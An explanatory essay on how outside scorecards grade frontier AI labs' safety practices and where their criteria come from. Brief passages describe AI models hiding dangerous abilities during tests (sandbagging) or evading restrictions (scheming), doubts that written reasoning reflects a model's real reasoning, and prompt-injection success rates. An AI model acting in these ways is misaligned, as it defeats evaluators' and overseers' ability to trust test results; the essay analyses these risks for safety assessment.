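# Measuring safety at frontier AI labs when the right practices are not yet known

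## What lab safety scorecards measure, and what is not known

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their newest models can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and many researchers fear that later models could help someone make a biological weapon or become impossible for people to control. Outside groups therefore publish scorecards, which compare how the companies handle such risks by grading them on a fixed set of safety criteria.

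Much of what the graders read comes from the companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on how each company identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework. Usually, the company mainly promises that if tests show a model can do some dangerous thing, it will put certain safeguards in place before it goes further, or will stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists other common elements, including rules on when to test, who oversees compliance and how the policy itself may change. Beyond these common elements, the policies differ a good deal.

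Many safety frameworks go back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where companies from around the world agreed to write them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of the companies that published a framework and those that signed the agreement but published nothing. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework and warned that implementation "can be mixed". Outsiders want to know what each framework commits the company to do and whether the company does it.

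### Who grades the labs, and for whom

The groups that score AI companies on safety do so on their own initiative. In an early attempt, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge had 15 researchers score companies against 42 recommended policies. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, released its first ratings in October 2024. Chow (2024) reported in *Time* that its founder, Siméon Campos, wanted the ratings to produce a clear standard for how companies handle risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of SaferAI's method. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch (2025) alone and stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

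| Scorecard | What it assesses | Who grades | Companies | Criteria | Last appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in six domains, and models' results on safety tests | Panel of seven outside experts | 9 | 37 indicators | July 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues | The text of published safety frameworks, nothing else | SaferAI's researchers | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | July 2026 (ratings site) |
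| AI Lab Watch | Public information on what companies do about extreme risks | One person | 7 | Criteria in seven weighted categories | September 2025 |

Regulators have a direct interest in scorecards because the law now relies on companies' safety frameworks. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give their framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Regulators can enforce a commitment only if it is specific enough for them to identify a breach. Stelling and colleagues also have in mind investors, who want to know what risks they hold, and businesses that build products on another company's model and may inherit the liability. Campaigners use the grades in public. Engineers choosing an employer are also readers,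 because reputation affects hiring.

Labs also read the scorecards. Stelling and colleagues suggest an improvement for each of their 780 pairings of company and criterion, and they argue that one company's adoption of a practice is evidence against a rival's claim that the practice is unworkable. Companies may soon commission their own grading. Six American firms signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 under which an outside party should assess their safety practices and report to a committee of the board, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Such an assessor would work at the company's invitation, whereas the scorecards in the table don't require anyone's permission.

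Some ratings grade models, not companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker run by the testing company Gray Swan, with 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for models that act on a user's behalf. These ratings are easy to confuse with lab scorecards, and the two overlap, since four of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index are results on safety benchmarks. But a model can refuse every harmful request in a test while the company that made it leaves it open to theft or has nobody with the power to stop a release.

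### The basic terms

A lab's underlying safety is how far its conduct in fact lowers the chance of serious harm, and nobody can observe that directly. The same problem arises with restaurant kitchens, although they are easier to grade. Diners care about a restaurant's underlying safety, meaning the chance that dinner will make them ill, and a health inspector cannot see that chance.

So the inspector measures a proxy, an observable thing that stands in for underlying safety, such as the temperature of the fridges. The line headed "cold storage" on the inspector's form is an indicator, a named item on which the inspector collects evidence. The form also needs a criterion, a rule that sets what score the evidence earns. For example, a fridge at 5 degrees or below might earn full marks and a warmer one half marks.

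The usefulness of the resulting score depends on its validity and reliability. Validity is how well a score reflects what the graders want to measure. The cold-storage score has some validity if restaurants with cold fridges poison fewer people, but very little if most poisonings come from cooks who do not wash their hands. Reliability is how often different inspectors, or one inspector on two occasions, give the same score to the same evidence. A highly reliable score can still be nearly useless, because a good thermometer makes the cold-storage score reliable even if fridge temperature hardly affects poisonings.

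One criterion in SaferAI's scheme is that a framework must clearly state, for each kind of risk, the most risk the company is willing to accept. The company can describe this limit in words, for example as a scenario. The grader picks a score from 0 to 100%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scores may be unreliable, because reasonable graders could disagree over whether to rate a passage "partially addressed" (25%) or "moderately addressed" (50%). They also acknowledge that the scores have limited validity, because they check that a commitment is present but cannot tell whether it is any good. A company could earn credit for promising an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to do it properly.

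The choice of proxy can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI place Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute rank Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI's graders read only the companies' safety frameworks, and Meta's contained more explicit commitments on some points. The other graders also counted things like published safety research. Both rankings may be accurate for what they measure, but they don't settle which company is safer.

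### Whether a practice works, how much is enough, and when it is needed

Stein-Perlman (2025) presented the rebuilt AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* and wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers". A reader asked what a score of 100%, or of 37%, would mean. Full marks for a cold fridge in a food hygiene inspection are meaningful because microbiologists know at what temperatures bacteria multiply, but lab graders have no such knowledge for many of the practices they score. SaferAI admits in the introduction to its ratings, reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, that "we don't currently know how to properly manage AI risks".

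The right practice can be unknown in several ways. Suppose a restaurant starts serving a newly discovered shellfish. The inspector may not know whether chilling it helps. If she knows that it helps, she may not know how cold is cold enough. Even if she knows the right temperature, she may not know how long after the catch chilling starts to matter. Similarly, it may be unclear how capable a lab's models must be before a safety practice starts to matter.

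One open question is whether a practice works at all. Labs put serious effort into interpretability research, which tries to find out what a model is computing by reading its internal workings, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers to catch bad intentions. One indicator in the AI Safety Index gives credit for publishing research in areas like interpretability. Yet reviewers on the Index's panel doubted both as ways to keep powerful models safe. One objected that "detection is not prevention", that interpretability addresses most problems when it would need to address all of them, and that it draws attention away from the setting in which people use the model. A similar objection to chain-of-thought monitoring is that the written reasoning may not be the model's genuine reasoning.

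Detection can do more for safety than the slogan suggests, because a lab that finds something wrong with a model can decline to release it. This only helps if the detection is trustworthy, which is not yet settled. These views are also the opinions of individual reviewers, not experimental results. A grader who awards points for interpretability is taking one side of an open scientific question.

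Even when a safeguard clearly helps, it can be hard to know whether it helps enough. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it will follow them. In Gray Swan's tests, as iAfrica reported, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Whether Google's lower rate is good enough depends on what the model can access and how many attempts a real attacker gets, which may be far more than 15.

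To show that its safeguards are adequate, a company would have to state how much harm it will accept, and at what probability, and then demonstrate that the safeguards keep the risk below that level. Stelling and colleagues call this level the risk tolerance. They found that companies often defined it with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable condition. A grader can see that such a company has safeguards, but the company has given no standard to judge them by.

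It is also unclear when a practice becomes necessary. Stein-Perlman's categories in AI Lab Watch reflect this uncertainty. He says companies should prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm", and should prepare to protect their models against the most capable hacking organisations in the world by the time AI "massively boosts R&D". Few people would dispute that a sufficiently dangerous model needs that much protection, but people disagree about which model will be the first to need it. A lab without such security today might be dangerously late, or it might sensibly be spending its money elsewhere for another year, and outsiders can't tell which from the missing security alone.

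For misuse, at least, the condition no longer looks remote. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them. Yet the institute's reviewers found that the thresholds in companies' frameworks are rarely quantitative, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

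Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 75% for risk governance (who decides, who checks) and 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that people are still developing. If so, a low mark for governance is better evidence of neglect than a low mark for risk analysis.

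Some safety practices are known to insiders but hidden from outsiders, such as how a company protects its models' weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The Future of Life Institute does not grade what companies spend on this protection, because companies rarely disclose it. A company's security staff know what they have installed, and an auditor with access could find out in a few weeks. Even with full access, the auditor could not find out whether interpretability works, because the lab does not know either. Some of what matters for protecting weights is also unknown to the labs, since nobody knows how capable a model must be before its lab has to withstand the strongest attackers.

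### Why there is no accident record to learn from

Other dangerous industries faced the same questions and got many of their answers from disasters. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, regulators change a rule, and accident figures over the following years show whether the change helped. After many such cases, engineers know what works and how large a safety margin they need. Stelling and colleagues take their criteria from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, but they give reasons why frontier AI labs may not be able to learn their practices the same way.

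Some of the possible harms from frontier AI are irreversible or global. If an AI-assisted biological weapon kills people on a large scale, or people permanently lose control of a system, there may be no chance to revise safety rules and try again. Capabilities may also improve quickly and unpredictably, so that a dangerous ability arrives before anyone has built a safeguard for it. Lessons from one generation of models may be out of date by the next.

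Their third reason is that an advanced model might interfere with the process meant to keep it safe. It might hide a dangerous ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, or get around the restrictions on its use, which is a form of what they call scheming. This has no real parallel in aviation, because a cracked wing is still cracked when it is inspected. If a model can hide a dangerous ability, a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than a clean maintenance record, and it gets weaker as models become more capable.

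The last item on their list is competition, because companies that expect AI to transform the world have a strong motive to put speed before safety. This seems the least distinctive of the four items, since airlines also compete. Still, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors' actions.

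Stelling and colleagues mostly describe what could happen, and their argument is strongest for catastrophes. An accident record has begun to build up for lesser harms. Families have sued AI companies over suicides that they link to chatbots, and the 2026 AI Safety Index has a new indicator for serious incidents and how companies responded. Artificial Analysis points to recent cases in which models did damage while persistently pursuing a goal. Graders can learn from these incidents, though perhaps not what they most need to know. One reviewer for the Index observed that the largest harms so far, in mental health and cybersecurity, arguably come from models that comply too readily with their users. Fixing that would not show whether a lab could catch a model that was hiding what it can do.

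## Where criteria come from when there is no agreed standard

Graders have no accident record to learn from, so they have to get their criteria elsewhere. They have tried five sources, usually in combination: rules from related industries, the opinions of experienced practitioners, the practices of whichever lab seems most careful, their own theories of how AI could cause harm, and government guidance.

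### Borrowing from other dangerous industries

SaferAI's criteria start from *A frontier AI risk management framework* (2025) by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, which combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with some that AI companies had begun to use. Under its four parts, a company should work out what could go wrong (risk identification), decide how much risk it will accept and how it will notice when it is nearing that limit (risk analysis and evaluation), put safeguards in place (risk treatment), and settle who makes these decisions and who checks them (risk governance).

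Under the scheme, a company first states its risk tolerance, which is how much harm it considers acceptable. It then picks a key risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a model's result on a test of hacking skill. It pairs this with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. If the model passes a set level of hacking skill, the safeguards must reach a set level too. The company also has to argue, from step-by-step accounts of how harm could come about, that safeguards at that level keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. If it can't get the safeguards to that level, it should pause.

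Stelling and colleagues broke the four parts down into 65 criteria, each with a checklist of things to look for in a company's framework. Each part counts for a quarter of the total score. Criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks", is about stating the most risk a company will accept. The limit must be clear and explicit for every kind of risk, though it can be the same for all of them. The checklist's suggested measures are economic damage for cyberattacks and the number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons, but a scenario described in words is also enough.

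Two companion criteria are harder to meet. Criterion 2.1.1.2 requires a company to attach probabilities to its scenarios, and 2.1.1.3 requires a fully numerical limit that combines severity with probability. The paper's glossary gives the example of less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million of economic damage per year. Meta scored 75% on the verbal criterion because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it means to prevent for each kind of risk. xAI scored 50% because it names a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage from misuse, but nothing comparable for loss of control. No company scored above 10% on 2.1.1.2, and all twelve scored zero on 2.1.1.3.

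This approach assumes that managing the risks of frontier AI has the same general structure as managing the risks of a reactor, even if the details differ. None of these criteria specifies what a company's limit should be. A grader can therefore use them while the right practice is unknown, because she can check whether a company has named a limit without knowing what the right limit is. However, two companies could earn the same mark even if their limits differed by a factor of a thousand.

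One objection to the demand for numbers is that, with no accident record, "a 1% chance" is a guess. Stelling and colleagues answer part of this by arguing that a company that chooses its safeguards has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes the level down. Writing it down lets outsiders dispute it and notice when the company loosens it. This seems right about stating a limit but less convincing about probabilities, because outsiders would have little data to settle a dispute about them.

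A bigger difficulty is that some of the borrowed criteria cover practices that barely exist yet. SaferAI expects companies to describe "assurance processes", which are ways to show that a model won't cause harm even when it is able to. The best score was OpenAI's 30%, and the median for loss-of-control safeguards was 6%. A company with a low score here may be negligent, or it may be admitting that nobody knows how to do this.

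The paper calls its criteria an "aspirational benchmark" rather than a description of what companies do or could do now. SaferAI chose this benchmark because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from an AI company that they get from other high-risk industries. The choice is defensible, but it means that Anthropic's 34%, the highest score, is measured against what a mature industry would do, which no company could fully match today.

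Standards from other industries also have gaps. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. They found that the standards include things the frameworks often omit, such as a definition of risk, reasons for where thresholds are set, and a commitment to provide enough staff and money. But the standards are abstract, and those for AI predate general-purpose models. ISO, the main standards body, reviews its documents every five years. General standards like ISO 31000 do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, and they rarely mention stress tests by outsiders, which Ziosi and colleagues consider crucial for frontier AI.

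A grader who copied the standards word for word would have missed outside stress-testing. SaferAI's list includes it because Campos and colleagues added practices from AI companies. Combining the two took judgement, and three people helped write both the 2025 framework and the scorecard. So the criteria depend on one group's interpretation of the lessons from nuclear power and aviation.

### Asking experts

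SaferAI also points out that many of its criteria include practices that experts broadly endorsed in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) A grader can turn such a survey into criteria by keeping the practices that most respondents think labs should adopt.

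Basing criteria on an expert survey assumes that specialists know more than they can yet prove. This is often true. Good cooks, for example, washed their hands before anyone could explain why it helped. But experts can also agree because they have read the same papers, or because the question is vague. Nearly everyone would agree that labs should test their models for dangerous abilities, but they would start to disagree if asked which tests to run, how often, and what result should stop a release. A grader needs answers to those questions. The survey also came out in May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, so the respondents had no experience of such policies.

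*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests more careful ways to use experts. Graders give a framework a grade from A to F according to how well it satisfies a set of criteria, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort behind it matches the stakes. The graders could be outside researchers who fill in a survey, or auditors. They could also take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade the framework, explain their reasons to one another at a workshop and then revise their grades if they wish.

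The Delphi study looks like the best of these methods for an unsettled practice, because it brings out the reasons behind experts' views. If two experts disagree about interpretability because one has missed a result that the other knows, an afternoon's discussion might settle it. If they disagree because they expect very different things of future models, discussion probably won't settle it, but the organisers will have learned that the disagreement is about more than the practice. One risk is that participants give way to whoever sounds most confident.

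A workshop would not fix the vagueness of the rubric's broad criteria. Stelling and colleagues point out that criteria like "robustness" name a good property but don't specify which practices would produce it. Two experts could both give a framework an A for robustness and have different safeguards in mind.

### Copying the best of the companies' own practices

Graders can also look at what companies already do. METR's list of elements common to company policies is an example. Companies are at least willing to commit to the practices on such a list, though a practice may be common because it works or because it is easy to adopt.

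SaferAI uses the companies differently, after scoring them. It took the highest score any company achieved on each of the 65 criteria and combined these scores using the usual weights. The result, which it calls the peer ceiling, is 51% overall, while the median company scores 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
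| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 11 |

Stelling and colleagues tentatively interpret a high ceiling with a low median as a sign that most companies have neglected a practice, and a low ceiling as a sign that the practice has yet to be invented. If this interpretation were reliable, graders could tell which low marks were the company's fault.

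However, the 28% for risk analysis looks like a mistake. This part of the framework has two components. Setting a risk tolerance has a weight of 35% and a ceiling of 23%, and putting the tolerance into operation has a weight of 65% and a ceiling of 48%. The weighted average of these ceilings is about 39%. The printed 28% is the score of the best single company, OpenAI. The paper's detailed results table instead gives 30%, which is the highest single score in that table, Meta's. The ceilings for the other three parts follow the stated method. With the correction, risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling, but it is closer to risk identification, and the gap doubles to 22 points.

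Some individual criteria also count against this reading, because a low ceiling can mean that every company has left out something it could do. All twelve companies score zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though a company could add that promise to its framework without inventing anything. The ceiling is also very low, at 10%, for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Yet Stelling and colleagues note that researchers have published methods for this, and that an earlier version of OpenAI's framework set up a workstream for identifying new kinds of risk.

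For some criteria on which every company scores low, the right practice is partly known. No company scores above 10% on stating a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, for example that attackers must succeed less than 1% of the time. Companies know how to measure attackers' success, but they lack an argument for choosing 1% over 5% or 0.1%.

High ceilings also need careful interpretation, because on 24 of the 65 criteria the top score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as frontier developers. One of these companies is G42, from the United Arab Emirates, which scored 90% for having a management committee dedicated to risk when no other company got more than 25%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. This has little effect on the total, since leaving G42 out lowers the governance ceiling by only five or six points. The more general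 problem is that a company with less capable models can promise a lot and may never have to deliver. Its high score shows that a company can put the commitment in writing, but not that a frontier lab can keep it.

The reading is fairly safe for governance, mainly because evidence from outside the scores supports it. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. For the rest, a grader would do better to check directly whether anyone has carried out the practice, in another industry or in published research. The peer ceiling can't show this because it covers only twelve companies' documents.

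If the companies are taken as the standard, that standard can also fall. When the best company weakens its framework, its rivals look better without having done anything. Some frameworks already leave room for this. Google DeepMind's current version lets the company justify a release by comparing the risk it adds with the risk competitors' models already pose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company when its competitors press ahead. That may be a good reason for a company to want flexibility, but it is also a reason for graders to keep a standard that the companies don't control.

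### Starting from a theory of catastrophe

An evaluator can also start with an account of how things will go wrong and work backwards to what a lab must do about it. AI Lab Watch is the clearest case. Its categories on misuse and model theft, for example, are based on disaster scenarios that a reader can examine and reject.

This method is appealing because it doesn't depend on precedent. An evaluator who thinks a practice would prevent a catastrophe can add it to the list even if no company does it, no survey mentions it and no law requires it. For example, the Future of Life Institute gave existential safety its own domain, although it says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. The domain covers a company's plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got better than a D+ in it, and six of the nine got an F.

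The objection is that such a scorecard builds in one view of the danger. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power, or the slow effect of chatbots on how people think, would write a different list and might well rank the companies differently. The Future of Life Institute concedes a similar limitation in its domain for current harms, which leaves out or understates both concerns because they are hard to measure. Readers who find talk of extinction overblown can at least disregard the existential safety grades, since the institute publishes each domain separately. Leaving those grades out would raise the averages of the three leading companies.

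Criteria borrowed from other industries do not settle which risks a safety framework should cover. SaferAI expects a framework to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and loss of control, including AI that does AI research by itself. Cohere, one of the smaller developers, explicitly excludes autonomous and self-replicating AI because it considers studies of the likelihood of such dangers immature. SaferAI gave Cohere 10% for coverage and 10% for justifying its exclusions. To raise the second score, Cohere would have to support the exclusions with scientific literature, a transparent threat analysis, or agreement from named outside experts.

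So the criterion puts the burden of proof on the company that leaves a danger out. That is sensible if loss of control could be as bad as many researchers fear, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly preparing for it. But Cohere objects that the evidence for this danger is weak, and anyone who adopts the criterion has rejected that objection before the grading begins.

### Using government guidance and law

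A grader who takes criteria from a government can avoid being accused of inventing them. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, a 2023 review from Cambridge by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, was an early attempt at this. It took its criteria from a document that the British government released on 27 October 2023, just before hosting the AI Safety Summit. The document set out 42 practices in nine categories. Six companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request, so the reviewers already had both the criteria and the evidence. They awarded two points where a policy met a practice, one where it might have, and none where it did not.

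The same six companies appear in SaferAI's later ratings:

| Company | Score against the UK's 42 practices, 2023 | Score on SaferAI's 65 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% |
| Amazon | 58% | 18% |
| Meta | 48% | 21% |

The two groups read different documents and scored them differently, so the columns can't show a trend. But much of the difference probably comes from the lists of criteria, not from the companies getting much worse. The British government had collected practices that it thought companies could follow at the time, while SaferAI had set out what a mature industry would do. A figure such as 75% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the criteria came from.

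Official criteria can be as vague as anyone else's. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected was too vague to fail. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, where it apparently took the government to mean user data rather than training data in general. Its low mark may reflect this misunderstanding more than how it handles data. Still, some practices exposed real gaps. No company had invited outsiders to assess its training data, and none met the practice on preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes being able to withdraw a model quickly.

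Guidance can also favor one side of an unresolved debate. Meta did worst in two categories, securing model weights and preventing misuse. The reviewers linked this to its strong support for releasing models openly for anyone to download and modify. According to the government's own document, open release of low-risk models may help outsiders study their safety, but it leaves the developer with fewer ways to stop misuse. A criterion about securing weights reflects that drawback but not the possible benefit to safety research.

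Official guidance is not independent of the companies either. One of the nine categories was "responsible capability scaling", and Anthropic was the only company that had published a policy of this kind, which it had done about five weeks earlier. The other companies lost points because their policies were unfinished or, in Microsoft's case, only referred to the one OpenAI was still writing. The government had in effect recommended one company's new and untested practice to the whole industry. The practice may have been good, but including it in an official document added no evidence that it worked.

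Graders can now draw on laws as well as guidance. For its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute matched its indicators to provisions of the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, some of them not yet in force. The expert panel sees these provisions next to the evidence, but the institute says they are only context and do not set grading thresholds. It encourages panelists to use their own judgement.

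That restraint seems wise. The Index covers companies in the United States, France and China. The institute also briefs its panel on Chinese rules, so that reviewers don't judge a Chinese company by what American law would lead it to publish. Meeting a legal minimum would also be a poor standard for the top grade, since every company that obeyed the law would earn it.

SB 53 is an especially awkward source of criteria because it penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a company could make compliance easier by promising less. The EU's Code is more useful because companies that sign it must submit frameworks that meet specified requirements. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of these requirements and suggest that the criteria could be adapted to check whether companies comply.

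### A practice that nobody has proposed

These sources overlap more than their variety suggests. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch co-wrote the review of the 42 British practices, and Schuett, who led the expert survey, commented on it. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and part of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch. Agreement between two scorecards on a criterion is therefore weaker evidence for it than agreement between unconnected groups would be. The scorecards are also likely to omit the same things.

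Suppose preventing a disaster requires a safeguard nobody has thought of yet. Other industries could supply it only if they had faced a similar problem, and airlines, for example, have never had to inspect an aircraft that behaves well because it is being inspected. A survey of experts would probably miss it, because respondents mostly rate the practices they are given. Comparing companies with the peer ceiling would not reveal the gap, because no company would be scored on a criterion nobody had written. An evaluator working from a theory of catastrophe would still have to think of the safeguard but could then add it immediately, while legislators would probably be the last to adopt it.

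Graders can still give companies credit for looking for unknown risks. To meet SaferAI's criteria on this, a framework must commit the company to searching for dangers outside the familiar list before each release of a frontier model. The company should use both its own staff and outsiders, and explain why they have enough time, access and expertise. No company scores above 10% on these criteria, and most score zero. Amazon and G42 suggest that their testing may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process designed to find such risks. Meta does much better on watching for new dangers after release, though its process starts only when a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end.

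A search for unknown risks finds dangers, but somebody still has to invent the safeguards. The search has to come first because people are unlikely to propose a safeguard against a danger they haven't noticed. SaferAI's weighting gives 5% of the total score to looking for unknown risks before release and a little over 1% to looking for them afterwards. A company that did both perfectly and nothing else would score lower than Cohere, which came last.

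## Wording a criterion for an unsettled practice

When nobody knows the right practice, a lab's mark can depend on how the evaluator words the criterion. A lab can get full marks under one criterion and zero under another for the same practice.

A criterion can name a measure, an outcome, a process, a condition or an argument. For a restaurant that serves raw fish, a food inspector could write all five:

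- Measure: the restaurant freezes its fish before serving it.
- Outcome: fewer than one diner in 100,000 falls ill from the fish.
- Process: the restaurant has a sound way of finding out what could make its fish unsafe and deciding what to do about it.
- Condition: the restaurant freezes its fish, or shows that it is ready to start as soon as it serves a species that often carries parasites.
- Argument: the restaurant presents a case, with evidence, that its fish is safe enough, and qualified reviewers can't find a serious hole in it.

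### Choosing between a measure, an outcome and a process

Government regulators faced much of this choice long before anyone graded AI labs. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they apply to. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions affect the public, for example through pollution or injuries. Rules that name a process apply to the planning, those that name a measure apply to the actions, and those that name an outcome apply to the effects.

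A rule that names a specific measure suits an industry in which most firms work in similar ways and the technology is stable, because the regulator can find one good method and require it everywhere. If firms differ or change quickly, the rule will be too strict for some and too lax for others, and it will weaken their incentive to look for a better method.

Naming an outcome avoids this problem because each firm can find its own cheapest way to comply. But the regulator has to be able to measure the outcome, or something that closely tracks it. Carbon dioxide is easy because the regulator can calculate a plant's emissions from what goes into it. Measuring many other harms is difficult or far too expensive.

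Coglianese and Lazer think the case for requiring a process is strongest when neither of these options is practical. The regulator then makes each firm work out what could go wrong, choose its own precautions and check that they work. One of their examples is American meat inspection. Inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every stage of production and the points where they could control them. For each point, the plant must set its own limit, monitor it, and plan what to do if something goes wrong.

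Frontier AI seems to be a similar case. The outcomes that worry graders most are catastrophes that have not happened, so graders have nothing to count. The labs resemble one another in many ways, but a safeguard that suits this year's models may not suit next year's. It makes sense, then, that SaferAI's criteria are mostly about whether a company's framework describes certain processes.

Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out how to reach a regulatory goal more easily than the government can. A meat plant knows its own production line and can rely on settled microbiology. A lab also knows far more about its models than a grader does, but it doesn't know whether interpretability methods would detect a deceptive one. A process criterion for an unsettled practice should therefore cover how the lab plans to find out whether the practice works. For example, the grader could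 look for planned experiments and a statement of what result would make the lab abandon the method.

Similarity between labs doesn't show that a measure works. Every lab could monitor its models' written reasoning the same way for ten years and still might miss the models that matter. A grader who wants to name a specific measure in a criterion needs evidence that it works, as well as labs similar enough for one rule to fit them all.

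Process rules also depend on enforcement. Federal inspectors can read a meat plant's plan and records and take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat can be in violation even if its plan looks good. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is much weaker. Firms that use large quantities must write a plan to reduce their use, and a state-authorised planner must certify it, but the law doesn't require firms to follow the plan. A scorecard based only on safety frameworks is closer to the Massachusetts law, although the public can read the frameworks but not the Massachusetts plans, which are confidential.

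### The 2024 exchange over AI Lab Watch

Many of the criteria in the first version of AI Lab Watch named specific measures. In the online discussion after its 2024 launch, Stein-Perlman said that criteria should ideally be objective and involve few judgement calls that readers can't follow. Named measures have that advantage, but they also led to a dispute in the discussion.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety started the discussion by writing that the deployment criteria seemed to penalise companies for releasing their models' weights, which he found odd because open release was not clearly bad at the time. Another commenter, who had given feedback on the project before the launch, at first disagreed with Hendrycks, but agreed after rereading the criteria.

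The deployment criteria began by letting a lab either keep its most powerful models on its own servers or name a risk assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. But other items gave points for safeguards such as KYC ("know your customer", a banking term for checks on customers' identity). No lab can reliably impose such checks on a model that anyone can download, so a lab that took the second option would lose points anyway.

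The commenter added that these safeguards were not worthwhile for the models of the time, which posed little risk. On this view, a lab with an excellent risk assessment policy should still get full marks if it releases weights when the benefits seem to outweigh the dangers. More generally, the commenter complained that the project required specific countermeasures somewhat arbitrarily, which was probably unavoidable with this approach.

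Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. He had not put much effort into this part because he didn't think better wording would change any lab's score. He suggested that a criterion like "use KYC" should give credit both to labs that run the checks and to labs that say or show they are ready to run them and have set a threshold for starting, provided the threshold isn't too high. This is a conditional criterion, which a lab can meet before it adopts the practice.

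He also saw drawbacks. More nuance makes criteria harder to read, and a lab behind the frontier may reasonably have built nothing yet. Even a lab that could introduce a safeguard might struggle to prove that it could.

The commenter then pointed out that under the new wording, a lab might get the points just by saying it would do something. For model weights, the commenter insisted that only actual security should count, and could think of no demonstration of mere capacity that would be fully convincing. A server that withstood well-funded professional hackers would come closest, but would demonstrate only part of what a lab needs.

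It makes sense to be stricter about security than about customer checks. A lab that has built a checking system can switch it on for its next model, but companies take years to build up security, as Hendrycks noted in the same discussion. A lab that starts working on security only when its model becomes worth stealing has probably started too late.

Hendrycks also objected to the credit the site gave for having someone work on scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. The lab didn't have to use the methods on the large models it released. According to Hendrycks, this credit was worth twice as much as red-teaming, which a grader can actually assess. He also thought the scorecard in effect counted the same work three times, and that a lab could easily present work on making models more capable as scalable oversight.

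The criterion measured an input, research funding, so a lab could meet it by hiring one person and ignoring the results. Funding research is sensible when no one knows what works, but a better criterion would ask for published findings, or for evidence that the lab had tried the method on a model it was about to release.

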